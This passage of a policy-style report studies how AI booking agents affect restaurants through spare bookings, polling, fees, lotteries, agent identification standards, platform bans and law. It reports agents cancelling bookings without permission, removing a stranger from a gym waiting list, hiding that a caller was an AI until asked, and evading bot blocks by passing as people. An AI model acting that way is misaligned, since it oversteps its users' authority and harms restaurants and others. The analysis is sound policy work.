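|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two explanations is that parents had felt they were imposing on a generous teacher, until the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. That service was cheap compared with a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

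Their other explanation does not depend on guilt. The contract with the centre did not say what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. Parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) found the same pattern in a follow-up with ten centres. Lateness rose most among families that had already been late more often.

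A French town got the opposite result when it began charging for late pick-ups. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups at 32 centres in Asnières-sur-Seine fell by about 40 per cent, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The charge for each quarter of an hour ranged from €1 for the poorest families to €10 for the richest, and the town could exclude children whose parents were repeatedly late. The town had spent a year working out the scheme with parents and staff, and explained it as a matter of respect for the staff's time.

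The French evidence is less solid than the Israeli evidence because it had no comparison group, and Deschamps and Pénin had to estimate the 2012 total from the 11 centres with complete records. Late pick-ups at those 11 fell by 42 per cent overall between the first five months of 2012 and the same months of 2013, but rose at three. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues recreated the Israeli situation in an online survey (*Is a Fine Still a Price?*), and people said they would be late less often if there were a fine. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but the doubling in Haifa is clearly not a general rule.

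The invented town shows how a fee too small to deter anyone could be worse than no fee. Suppose holding a spare by hand costs a diner £6, all of it embarrassment, and a £2 fee removes that embarrassment because she now feels she is paying her way. She pays the fee half the time, or £1 on average, so a spare that used to leave her £1 worse off now leaves her £4 better off. A £10 fee would leave her with no gain, even if it also removed the embarrassment.

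### Whether agents would treat a fee as permission

An agent feels no guilt, so a fee has none to remove. In the same example, a diner whose agent spared her the embarrassment was £5 ahead before the fee, and the £2 fee reduces her gain to £4. The fee works on her as economists would ordinarily expect, and raising it to £10 stops her.

A user's sense of what is fair still matters, because she gives the agent its instructions. A diner might tell her agent to hold only one table because taking two seems greedy. If the app then shows her a £2 fee for late cancellation, she may change her mind, as the parents did. The effect Gneezy and Rustichini found would then occur through the user, and the agent would follow her new instruction.

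The other explanation, about information, fits agents rather well. An agent can read the terms, work out the cost of breaking them and pay it whenever a spare booking is worth more. It may follow a price much more exactly than a person would. This makes a badly set fee more harmful, but a fee equal to the damage works better because it doesn't depend on anyone's conscience.

Asnières-sur-Seine never told parents how much lateness would lead it to exclude a child. A booking platform could likewise reserve the right to ban people who often cancel late without specifying a limit. That might restrain a single diner, but a developer with a million users could work out the limit from the accounts that lost access, while honest diners would not know it.

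Language models have also learned from human writing, in which people often treat paying a fee as meeting their obligation. An agent told to be considerate might avoid making spare bookings when there is no fee, but treat a posted fee as the restaurant's consent to them. A simple laboratory experiment could test this by giving agents the same booking task with no fee, a £2 fee and a £30 fee, and counting the spare bookings. If agents made more of them with the £2 fee than with no fee, they would be reacting as the parents did, whatever the reason.

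A fee also has to affect whoever makes the booking decisions. If the developer pays it out of a flat subscription, or the user never looks at her card statement, the agent has no reason to limit its bookings.

### Taking more bookings than tables

Airlines sell more tickets than they have seats because they expect some passengers not to come. Resos advises most restaurants against overbooking because they have less data than airlines and no equivalent of putting passengers on the next flight. It bases this advice on its no-show figures and reports no trial of overbooking.

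A short calculation supports the advice, at least for now. Suppose a restaurant with 20 tables accepts 21 bookings, and each party independently has a probability *p* of not turning up. The chance that all 21 turn up is (1 − *p*)²¹. At Resos's average no-show rate of 2.33 per cent, that is 61 per cent, so on most nights the restaurant has to turn a party away. On 37 per cent of nights, the extra booking fills a table that would otherwise be empty, which is worth an average of £22 a night across all nights. Overbooking pays only if turning a party away costs the restaurant less than £36, including any business it loses later.

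If the restaurant can't refill tables that diners cancel late, *p* is about 9 per cent. It then turns a party away on only 14 per cent of nights, and overbooking pays unless turning a party away costs it more than about £336. If agents made spare bookings common, many more restaurants would be tempted to overbook.

Overbooking makes up for parties that don't show up, but it can leave a party that does without a table. The calculation of how many extra bookings to take also assumes that parties cancel independently. Thousands of agents running on the same model might all keep or cancel their bookings in response to the same weather forecast. The restaurant could then be half empty one Friday and have more parties than tables the next.

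### Drawing lots instead of racing

Fees do little to reduce polling, because the agents that check a page thousands of times do want the table. They check so often because the first request gets it. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2021), in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems*, studied the same problem in public offices and proposed allocating appointments by lottery.

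German consulates require visa applicants to book an appointment. In Beirut in 2014, free appointments disappeared almost as soon as the consulate released them, yet many of the people who had supposedly booked never came. Resellers were using software to book the appointments under invented names. When a reseller found a customer, the software cancelled the booking and instantly rebooked it in the customer's name. Some people paid as much as $500, according to the American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021).

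The consulates tried waiting before they reissued cancelled appointments, but the software still found them first. Keeping the release time secret would not help either, because it favours whoever can watch the page all day, which for restaurant tables means agents.

Under the proposed system, the office collects requests for a fixed period, such as a day. If there are enough appointments, everyone gets one; otherwise, the office draws lots. A request that arrives in the first second has the same chance as one that arrives in the last hour. A cancelled appointment goes into the next day's draw, so a reseller can't pass it to a customer.

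The draw and the block on transfers are both necessary. If cancelled appointments went to the first taker, resellers could enter the draw under many invented names and then transfer the appointments they won to customers. If the office blocked transfers but still rewarded speed, people would pay resellers to book for them under their real names. With both in place, paying a reseller to enter the draw gives a person no better chance than entering it herself.

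In the experiment, which Hakimov and colleagues described in a 2019 working paper, 240 people in Berlin played 40 rounds in groups of six. One person in each group could pay 150 points to become a reseller for the round. Each round had four appointments, and either all five of the others wanted one or only three did. An appointment was worth between 50 and 100 points to each person who wanted one. The table gives results from the second half, after everyone had tried both systems.

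| Result | First come, first served | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Resellers who entered, five seekers | 79% | 20.5% |
| Resellers who entered, three seekers | 47% | 7.5% |
| Average reseller profit, five seekers | 22.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Seekers' earnings, five seekers (adjusted for the shortage) | 37 points | 69 points |
| Seekers' earnings, three seekers | 55 points | 74 points |

When demand was high, about 90 per cent of appointments went to seekers under both systems. The lottery mainly let seekers keep the money that resellers had been taking. It also gave less weight to how much each person wanted an appointment, because resellers had sold to those willing to pay. Every group tried the two systems in the same order, so experience may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain such a large fall in reselling.

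A lottery would remove nearly all the waste in the polling contest. Each of the 100 agents would send one request instead of making 4,950 page checks, and would still have the same chance of getting the £50 table. Each agent's expected gain would rise from half a penny to almost 50p.

This works only if each diner can enter once. If an agent could enter as often as it liked, its chance of winning would be its share of all entries, the same formula as in the original contest. Each agent would then make 4,950 entries instead of 4,950 page checks, and the waste would be as large as before.

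A separate lottery at every restaurant could also create more spare bookings. Suppose a diner's agent enters ten draws for Friday, which few people would do by hand, and each draw has a one-in-five chance. On average the agent would win two tables, and it has a 62 per cent chance of winning at least two.

A platform could avoid this by running one draw for all its restaurants. Hakimov and colleagues suggest letting applicants rank the slots they would accept. For restaurants, each diner would submit a list such as "the bistro at eight, the bistro at seven, the Thai place at eight". The platform would put the diners in random order and give each the highest choice on her list that was still free, so nobody would get more than one table. A diner would gain nothing by lying about her preferences, since they don't affect her place in the order.

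Hakimov and colleagues also mention giving extra lottery tickets to people who have waited a long time. That seems fair for visas, but agents could build up tickets by entering draws for dinners their users don't want.

A daily lottery suits a famous restaurant that releases its tables a month ahead, but it is too slow for a table that becomes free at five on Friday afternoon. On the day, the restaurant could hold a draw every ten minutes, and agents would still gain nothing by being milliseconds faster. In the last hour, it would do better to give the table to a walk-in customer.

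A lottery inconveniences spontaneous guests. Oddle reports that about 57 per cent of bookings for two in Singapore are made less than a day ahead, and many of those diners would rather have a definite answer now than wait for a fair chance at a table. Ordinary restaurants with free tables have no reason to make them wait. A lottery would most help people who can't be online when tables are released at noon.

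### One table per person

The simplest rule against spare bookings is to let each person hold only one table for the same evening. A platform can enforce this among its own restaurants by refusing a second booking that overlaps with the first, but a limit across rival platforms would require them to share their records.

A limit of one booking per person still lets agents hold several tables for the same dinner. A couple with an account each can hold two, and six friends can hold six. The platform could ask for every guest's name, but many diners would object to giving their friends' details to book a casual meal.

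OpenTable removes diners who miss four bookings, but this limit would have little effect on agents, because an agent can cancel every spare booking at the last minute and never miss one. To cover this, the platform would also have to count late cancellations, perhaps with less weight than no-shows, and exclude those where the restaurant refilled the table.

Restaurants can also put a name on each booking and refuse to seat anyone else. This works against resellers only if staff check names. The American Economic Association notes that the lottery for appointments would probably fail at concerts and big sporting events for that reason. Named bookings also don't prevent spare bookings, because a diner can hold three tables in her own name.

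People who fall ill also lose out when bookings are non-transferable. According to Toast, which sells payment systems to restaurants, the French Laundry in California charges a non-refundable prepayment starting at around $425 a person, but lets guests transfer it to someone else. This protects both the restaurant and the guest, but it also allows guests to resell at a profit. A restaurant could prevent this by taking the table back, offering it to the next person on its list and refunding the original guest once it is filled.

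Waiting lists need a limit as well. Hakimov and colleagues point to Stockholm's queue for rented flats, where the wait has reached 20 years and parents sign up newborns in case they need a home later. An agent could similarly put its user on the list of every good restaurant for every Friday of the year. If each diner could join only two or three lists for an evening, a restaurant with a free table would call fewer people who had already eaten.

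A strict limit would inconvenience people who book for others, such as a daughter who arranges dinner for her parents on the same night as her own. It would also be harder to enforce for a small restaurant that keeps its bookings in a paper diary, because the restaurant can count how often a name appears in its own diary but can't check bookings at other restaurants.

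## Agent design, identification and access rules

Deposits and lotteries work even when a restaurant can't tell which bookings come from agents. Other remedies depend on how developers build their agents, or on whether a website can recognise an agent and decide how to treat it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare training an agent to behave well with teaching people to drive, and systems outside the agent with traffic lights and speed cameras.

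### Rules a developer could build in

The most useful rule for a booking agent would be to hold only one table per meal. Before booking, the agent would check whether its user already has a table at an overlapping time and, if so, ask which one they want. Unlike a platform, the agent can check its bookings on both Resy and OpenTable, but it would miss a table the user booked themselves unless it can read their email or calendar.

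The rule needs a small exception for changing tables. An agent that cancels a table at eight before booking a better one at seven could end up with neither, so it should book the new table first and cancel the old one seconds later. The limit also has to apply to each user, not each program. Chan and colleagues note that an agent can create sub-agents and divide a job among them. If the limit applied to each program, three sub-agents could each hold a table without breaking the rule.

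A considerate agent would also release a table as soon as its user no longer wanted it. This can conflict with another sensible rule, to ask the user before cancelling anything. Instinct, for example, should have asked before it cancelled a flight when its user only wanted to read the terms. But if a diner with a Friday evening booking doesn't see the agent's question until nine that night, the restaurant has an empty table. The agent could avoid this by asking when it books, "If I haven't heard from you by Thursday noon, may I let this one go?"

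Chan and colleagues point out that people ignore warnings that come too often, so an agent that asked too many questions would defeat the purpose of asking. Muse's existing checks before purchases mainly protect the user. To protect restaurants, it would have to check before booking a second table. People in Köbis and colleagues' dice experiments cheated less when they had to spell out a rule. An agent might similarly hold fewer spare tables if its user had to ask for one explicitly than if it could infer the wish from "keep my options open".

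A cap on polling is easy to build in, but it fails if only some developers adopt it. Suppose 100 agents want the same table and each checks the page every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. If one developer drops the cap and its agent checks every nine seconds, that agent makes 9,600 checks a day, slightly more than the other 99 combined, and has about an even chance of getting the table. When a table comes free, a platform could remove the reason to poll by messaging everyone waiting and drawing lots among those who reply within ten minutes.

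An agent making a phone call should say at the start that it is an AI. It should also name its developer and record any request not to call again. According to Faisal, the agent that called Bouchon Racine admitted it was an AI only when Dave Strauss asked, replying "Yes this is an AI booking process." Developers have a reason not to disclose this, since some restaurants would hang up, but Google had Duplex introduce itself years ago.

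The last rule, never to change or cancel another person's booking, should have no exceptions. The gym in Melbourne could also have enforced it by letting each member's login cancel only that member's own place.

| Rule | What the user gives up | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| One table per meal | The option of deciding late | A platform, among its own restaurants |
| Release unwanted tables at once | Nothing | Nobody, since only the user knows when she changed her mind |
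| Cap on polling | Some chance of a popular table, if other agents have no cap | The platform, from its traffic |
| Say at the start of a call that it is an AI | Bookings at restaurants that hang up | The restaurant |
| Leave other people's bookings alone | A place in the queue that wasn't hers | The business that runs the queue |

Anthropic and OpenAI publish general rules for how their models should behave. But an agent can't tell from a general duty to avoid harming others whether booking a second table counts as harm, especially when it can't see whether the restaurant will refill the table. Explicit bans worked best in the dice experiments, so a developer would probably do better to write "one table per meal" than "be considerate to restaurants".

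### Would users leave a considerate agent?

A developer that adopts these rules may lose customers to one that doesn't. In the invented town, a spare booking was worth £5 to its holder, and a developer's users were better off without spare bookings only if the developer served most of the town's diners.

No company is likely to be close to that share. *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots* (Tunguz, 2026) cites figures from the security company HUMAN, which found that Meta's Muse produced 59 per cent of the agent traffic it observed in October 2026 and OpenAI's agents produced 30 per cent. Most diners don't use an agent, so even Meta's share of diners must be far lower. But the figures do suggest that Meta and OpenAI would change how most agents behave if they both changed their defaults.

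The £5 also overstates the temptation to switch, because a diner doesn't want a spare booking for every dinner. If she wants one for one dinner in four, the pushier agent is worth £1.25 more to her per dinner. A booking platform could outweigh that by giving considerate agents benefits such as live table times and bookings that don't fail halfway through. If these saved her more than £1.25 worth of trouble per dinner, she would prefer the considerate agent for selfish reasons.

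Chan and colleagues hope for a "race to the top" in which businesses prefer agents with a certificate of good conduct and developers compete to earn one. In *CoopEval*, contracts and mediation likewise made models more cooperative by changing their incentives. But certificates can mislead. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

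A platform would do better to rely on its own records, such as the share of each agent's bookings that end in a late cancellation. It can use them only if it knows which agent made each booking.

### How a website can check which agent is calling

In October 2026 eBay locked the account of Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, because more than 20 new listings had appeared on it suspiciously quickly. It deleted the listings, reset his password and suggested that he run antivirus software. Wennerberg had been trying out Instinct, an AI assistant, and nobody had broken into his account, according to Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that a site can hardly distinguish an agent's actions from its user's when the agent works through a browser with the user's login.

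A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would let an agent identify itself. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version, a draft dated 1 September. They work at Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and at Google. The method uses a pair of linked keys. The developer keeps one key secret and signs messages with it, and anyone can check the signatures with the other. For the Friday table, it would work like this:

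1. The developer publishes its public key at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent requests the restaurant's booking page, it attaches that address and a signature made with the secret key. The signature covers at least the name of the site and carries an expiry time, which should normally be no more than 24 hours away.
3. The booking site fetches the public key from the address and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key, so it needn't fetch it every time.
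4. If the signature is valid, the site knows that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. It can then log, limit, admit or block traffic from that address.

The address is much harder to fake than the name a browser or bot reports, which any program can copy. It is also easy to set up, since the developer and the restaurant don't need a prior relationship.

However, a valid signature doesn't establish that the agent is harmless or that its user authorised the booking. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a credential can verify what an agent is but not what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same request. A signature also doesn't prove that an AI is involved, because an ordinary script could use an agent's identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes.

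The scheme is also voluntary. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that some agents don't identify themselves and that many can solve the puzzles sites use to keep out bots. Meunier and Major warn sites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, because most web requests, including those people make, don't have one. Web Bot Auth also covers only web traffic, so it would not have helped Strauss when he picked up the phone. Chan and colleagues suggest that internet calls could carry the identity of the person who controls the agent, but this would help a restaurant only if its phone displayed that identity.

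### How it can check whom the agent acts for

Web Bot Auth does not identify the user, and booking limits work poorly without that information. Suppose a platform allows each signed address 1,000 page loads an hour. A developer with 10,000 users looking for tables could check for each of them only once every ten hours, while someone running an agent at home could check every 3.6 seconds. The protocol also doesn't prevent that person from setting up ten addresses to get ten times the allowance.

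A diner could also identify herself to the platform by logging in on its own page and giving her agent permission to make and cancel bookings in her name. The platform would then issue a *token*, a code that represents this permission, and the agent would send it with each signed request. The platform would identify the agent by its signature and use the token to check whose account the agent was using and what it was allowed to do. If the diner stopped trusting the agent, she could cancel the token without changing her password.

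Many online services already use such tokens. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a standard version that would link an agent to its user's existing account without revealing the user's identity, and websites could use it to set limits. But Chan and colleagues point out that each token in use today works with only one service. Resy learns nothing from an OpenTable token, so a diner could still hold a table on each.

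To catch that, both platforms would have to recognise the same person. Chan and colleagues call the general process *identity binding*, and compare it to number plates, which link a car to its owner through a registry. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it only for good reason. For restaurants, the intermediary could give each diner one voucher per evening. A platform would accept the voucher without learning the diner's name and report it as used, after which no other platform would accept it. This would enforce one table per person across the whole town, but the intermediary would know which nights each person went out to dinner.

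### What identification makes possible, and what it costs

Once a platform can recognise agents, it can keep a record of how each one behaves. A record for each developer is the easiest to keep, but it treats all of that developer's users alike. If users of one agent cancel a tenth of their bookings late and the platform cuts off the agent, it also punishes the users who did not cancel late. A record for each diner is fairer because it lets the platform limit only those who often cancel late, but it requires much more personal information.

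Identifying agents also helps when something goes wrong. A gym that knew which agent had removed a stranger from its waiting list could put the stranger back and report the incident to the agent's developer. Chan and colleagues call such reversals *rollbacks* and warn that if they were too easy, developers and users might become careless. A restaurant can't roll back a table left empty on a Friday night, so it would need compensation instead.

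To claim compensation, the restaurant would have to prove what the agent had asked for. An ordinary Web Bot Auth signature might not be enough, because it need not cover the contents of a booking form. If a couple ended up with a table for five, the signature could show that the agent had contacted the site but not that it had entered the number five. The draft also lets an agent sign a summary of the contents, and a platform could ask for this on every booking.

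How much privacy people lose depends on who runs the agent. Millions of people use Muse, so Meta's signature reveals little about any one of them. A person who runs OpenClaw at home with her own key would have her own signature, and any two restaurants could recognise her by comparing records. For this reason, Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to one person, but someone who runs an agent alone can hardly avoid it. Chan and colleagues also worry about leaks of identity records and about people who need anonymity for their safety.

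Small developers can produce a signature with little more than a key and a web page. Getting sites to accept it may be harder. A platform that admits Meta's and OpenAI's agents already covers nearly nine-tenths of the agent traffic that HUMAN observed, so it may not bother to assess anyone else's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* foresees a web with two tiers, in which trusted agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. Large companies could also keep their identification systems incompatible with their competitors'. Chan and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that can't transfer its profile from Yelp to Google.

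### Why Resy bars bots and welcomes chatbots

According to Faisal, Resy has banned bots outright after agents swarmed restaurants on its platform and kept refreshing its pages. Yet it offers tables through ChatGPT and Claude, and OpenTable similarly works with ChatGPT and Muse.

The two policies are consistent if Resy objects only to agents it hasn't chosen. A connector lets Resy decide what an agent can see, how often the agent can look and which details the diner has to give. It also brings in business. Resy presents its ChatGPT connector as part of an effort to "create new demand channels for restaurants". In *Diners Are Asking AI Where to Eat*, Ganeles tells restaurateurs that 20 per cent of diners, and 40 per cent of Generation Z, already use AI to look up venues. Ganeles writes for Resy, so the article is partly an advertisement. Ganeles also says that diners can complete a booking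 inside Claude, which conflicts with Resy's own instructions.

Connectors should therefore reduce polling, but not necessarily spare bookings. The connector has made it easier for ChatGPT users to book a spare table, but they still have to cancel it elsewhere. Adding a way to cancel in the chat would be an easy improvement.

### Bans, paid access and open doors

Other companies have made very different choices. Most of the examples below come from a 17 October 2026 report by The Verge, which Slashdot quotes at length.

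| Company | Policy on customers' agents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme | Slashdot |
| Delta Air Lines | Stops agents from booking tickets | Slashdot |
| United Airlines | Bans agents and may cancel tickets they book, even if the passenger supervised | Tunguz |
| Williams-Sonoma | Bans agents that lack its written permission | KQED |
| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | Keep agents out of customers' accounts | Slashdot |
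| Amazon | Blocks Muse | Slashdot |
| Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy | Let Muse shop on their sites, as Meta's partners | Slashdot |
| Shopify | Opened its network of shops to agents | Slashdot |

Yelp's policy is more like a fee than a ban. A licence fee keeps out developers who can't afford it but may not change how an agent behaves once the developer has paid. Delta's rule is narrower because it covers bookings but not searches.

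Williams-Sonoma, which sells kitchenware and furniture, went furthest. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reports that its new terms forbid customers to let any assistant use their accounts or buy things for them. The terms also make customers responsible for everything that happens on their accounts, "whether or not you authorized that activity". The company has its own AI assistant, Olive.

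The same terms require any automated tool to identify itself. An agent will probably be blocked if it complies, but may get in if it passes for a person. If many sites block agents that identify themselves, developers will have little reason to adopt identification, and more users will probably look for ways around the blocks. Identification is more likely to spread if sites offer benefits to agents that sign their requests, such as faster pages or a higher limit on searches.

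*Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) attributes some blocks to security measures or deliberate bans, and others to sites mistaking agents for scrapers, programs that copy a site's contents in bulk. An agent that signed its requests would be easier to tell apart from a scraper.

Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, reports that Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by arguing that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. Whether this loses the business a sale depends on whether it has anything left to sell. Suppose agents bring a restaurant 100 bookings, and users cancel 20 of them late. On quiet Mondays, the other 80 parties may be extra customers, worth £4,800 at a margin of £60 per table. On busy Fridays, other diners would have taken all 100 tables. If those diners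 had all turned up, and each late cancellation costs the restaurant £30, the agents have cost it £600. The restaurant would do best to admit agents on Mondays and restrict them on Fridays.

### What a ban says about harm

A site may block agents to protect its own revenue rather than its other customers. Tunguz argues that Amazon and United block agents mainly because agents skip advertisements and decline extras, though both companies cite security. By his figures, Amazon sold $68.6 billion of advertising in 2025. At a profit margin of about 50 per cent, that would account for nearly all of the $34.4 billion profit it made outside cloud computing. United took in about $8 billion from seat upgrades, bags, credit cards and similar sources, compared with an operating profit of $4.7 billion.

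These comparisons are rough. The 50 per cent margin is an estimate, and if it were 30 per cent, advertising would account for only 60 per cent of Amazon's profit. United's $8 billion is revenue before costs, so it can't be compared directly with profit. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, writes about the companies' incentives but offers no evidence of how they made their decisions. Still, the amounts are large enough that both companies would have reason to block even a perfectly considerate agent.

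Neely adds that companies want to keep their customers' data and their direct relationship with buyers, and that some blocks may be an opening position in a negotiation over fees. The banks' security concerns are easier to accept as sincere, because an agent that makes a mistake with a bank account can lose its user's savings.

Restaurants have less advertising to protect. They sell wine and dessert at the table, where an agent can't skip them, so a restaurateur who objects to agents is more likely to worry about cancellations or phone calls. Booking platforms, however, compete with AI companies to be where diners choose a restaurant.

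The fact that a platform welcomes agents doesn't prove that they are harmless. Shopify collects about 3.1 per cent of each sale whether a person or an agent clicks "buy", as Tunguz notes, so it gains from letting agents in. A booking platform can also gain from extra bookings while its restaurants lose money on tables that stay empty.

Booking platforms could protect restaurants by setting conditions on access. In return for live table times, a developer could agree to sign every booking, hold only one table per diner per evening, let users cancel in the chat and pay £30 for each late cancellation. If its users held a million spare bookings a month and cancelled half of them late, the developer would owe £15 million. It would soon either stop its agents from holding spares or pass the charge on to the users who wanted them. A platform with 25,000 venues might be able to negotiate such terms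 with Meta or OpenAI, which a single restaurant could hardly do. Resy's announcement of its ChatGPT connector doesn't mention any terms of this kind.

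## What the law requires of agents and their makers

A platform can refuse to deal with an agent's developer, but a small restaurant has little bargaining power and may need the law's help. The closest law is New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which legislators wrote to stop the unauthorised resale of reservations.

### New York's reservation law

Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2024 that she had signed the act (Spectrum News 13, *Hochul signs bill on third party restaurant reservations*, 2024). It took effect on 17 February 2025 (Weiss, *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations*, 2025).

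New York State Senate's *Unauthorized restaurant reservations* (2025), the text now in force, covers any website, app or other internet service that offers or arranges restaurant bookings for customers, unless the restaurant's owner runs it. A service is exempt if it has a contract to distribute tables, either with the restaurant or with a company that got that right directly from the restaurant. Any other service needs the restaurant's written agreement before it may "list, advertise, promote, or sell" reservations there.

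The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, and each day at each restaurant counts as a separate violation. By Weiss's calculation, a site that listed seven restaurants without permission would risk $7,000 a day. The number of tables apparently makes no difference, so a service that sold 40 tables at one restaurant in a day would risk the same $1,000 as one that sold a single table.

It is less clear who would collect the money. Weiss writes that the attorney general or other agencies could bring cases and that restaurants and diners could sue resellers, but the text in force does not give restaurants or diners a right to sue. An amendment, New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A843* (2025), deleted a sentence about agencies bringing proceedings and every reference to official rules under the act. Courts will probably have to decide how the act applies to AI agents.

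The act has had some effect on resale. Appointment Trader stopped letting people trade New York tables, FOX Business reported, and business at Dorsia, a members' platform that works with restaurants, rose 35 per cent after the law took effect. At the time, California legislators were considering a similar bill, and Resy was talking to legislators about helping restaurants in states such as Illinois and Florida.

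### Does the act cover a diner's agent?

Jackson asked in October 2026 whether AI reservation apps are legal in New York. The act doesn't mention bots or AI, so the answer depends on what each service does.

A diner who runs OpenClaw at home probably isn't breaking this law. Her program might count as an internet service that arranges bookings, but she isn't listing, advertising, promoting or selling any. That would still be true if the program held three tables for Friday or checked a booking page 300 times an hour.

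ChatGPT's Resy connector probably qualifies for the exemption, because OpenAI deals with Resy and Resy deals with the restaurants. This assumes the restaurants' contracts give Resy the right to distribute their tables.

The hard case is a paid agent that books through public websites without a contract. It seems to fit the definition because it arranges bookings for customers, but it is unclear whether it sells reservations. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and gets a table at a famous restaurant has, loosely speaking, bought one. But the developer never held the table and charges the same in a month when the agent books nothing, so a court could reasonably decide that the developer sells software. A developer that charged $50 for each table its app obtained would find that argument harder to make.

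Developers could also be penalized for their advertising. A promise to get subscribers into 4 Charles Prime Rib might count as promoting reservations there, though a general claim that an agent can book restaurants probably wouldn't promote any particular one. An app that displayed available tables copied from restaurants' websites could be "listing" them, and doing so for 20 restaurants over 30 days would risk penalties of up to $600,000.

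The federal Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 bans getting around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or keep an online queue in order. It covers only tickets for concerts, plays, sports and similar public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary dinner reservation. A similar law for restaurants could cover agents that disguise themselves to get past Resy's blocks, but it would not stop an agent from openly booking two tables on a site that allows it.

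### British rules for personal agents

Two British regulators published statements when Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), which enforces consumer protection law, states that the same rules apply to AI agents as to any other product. A supplier has to explain an agent's risks and limits, give users easy control over what it does, and use fair terms. The terms should not surprise users about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

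After talks with the CMA, Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA does not say what changed, so it is unclear whether the new terms affect who pays for a wrong booking.

The Information Commission (ICO) enforces data protection law. In the *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), ICO chief executive Paul Arnold says Meta must ensure that users and the wider public can understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which will let the ICO examine the technology and users' feedback as Muse develops.

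These duties mainly protect users and personal data. The "wider public" could include a waiter whose voice an agent transcribes during a call, but data protection law doesn't protect the restaurant if the agent's user fails to show up.

Consumer law could still prevent some empty tables as a side effect. A user who knows that her agent won't cancel for her is more likely to cancel herself, and one who must approve each booking can catch a wrong date. But clear information doesn't discourage a user who wants to hold three tables, and an agent that offers to hold them may be doing exactly what was advertised.

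The regulators have set up an online form for customers to describe their experiences with agents. A similar form for restaurants would give the regulators some evidence of harm to third parties, which users have little reason to report.

### Who pays for a wrong booking

If a restaurant has the diner's card details, it will usually charge her first, whoever made the mistake. Whether she owes the money depends partly on whether the agent had authority to book for her. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services*, a law firm's note on travel-booking bots, lists other considerations, including how the service works, what the company told the customer and how she confirmed the booking. The company's terms may not settle the matter, even if they call the bot a mere tool.

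The diner can then try to recover the money from the developer. Morgan Lewis notes that consumer terms often limit a company's liability to what the customer paid for the service. If the limit were one month of a $20 subscription, the Los Angeles man whom Instinct left with an unwanted $200 restaurant charge would get back at most $20, and nothing if he were on a free plan. A British court might find such a limit unfair, especially if the company had advertised its agent as able to work unsupervised.

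The booking platform may be responsible if it gave the agent wrong information, such as an outdated cancellation policy. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) supports this, though it concerned an airline's own chatbot. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after the chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares, and it rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A restaurant whose voice AI misstates its cancellation fee could face a similar claim. The case offers much less guidance on mistakes by the diner's own agent, which the restaurant neither chose nor controls.

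The table gives the likely result in some common situations, though contracts and local law could change it.

| What happens | Who pays at first | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books a table without permission, and nobody comes | The user, if the restaurant has her card | The developer, up to any valid limit in its terms |
| The user approves a booking for the wrong day | The user | The user |
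| The platform shows the wrong cancellation deadline | The user | The platform |
| The user forgets that her agent can't cancel | The user | The user, unless the developer misled her |
| The agent cancels a spare booking late, and the restaurant charges a fee | The user | The user |
| The agent cancels a spare booking late, and there is no fee | Nobody | The restaurant, if it can't refill the table |

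Morgan Lewis suggests that a bot could ask the customer to confirm the date, number of people, price and cancellation terms before making riskier transactions, especially non-refundable bookings. It also recommends keeping records of chats and transactions to settle disputes. If an agent books a table for five for a couple, for example, the restaurant could use these records to check whether the couple asked for five or the agent got the number wrong.

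A restaurant could try to claim its loss from the developer, but the two usually have no contract. Without one, courts are often reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses, and few owners would go to court over £30.

### Using a site against its owner's wishes

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of the Comet web browser, over an AI assistant that could shop for users on Amazon's site. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome there. Perplexity had declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

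In its suit against Perplexity, Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A district judge granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026. The judge thought an agent might break the law by entering an account against the site owner's wishes, even with the user's permission (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). Courts suspended the injunction during the appeal, so it never took effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

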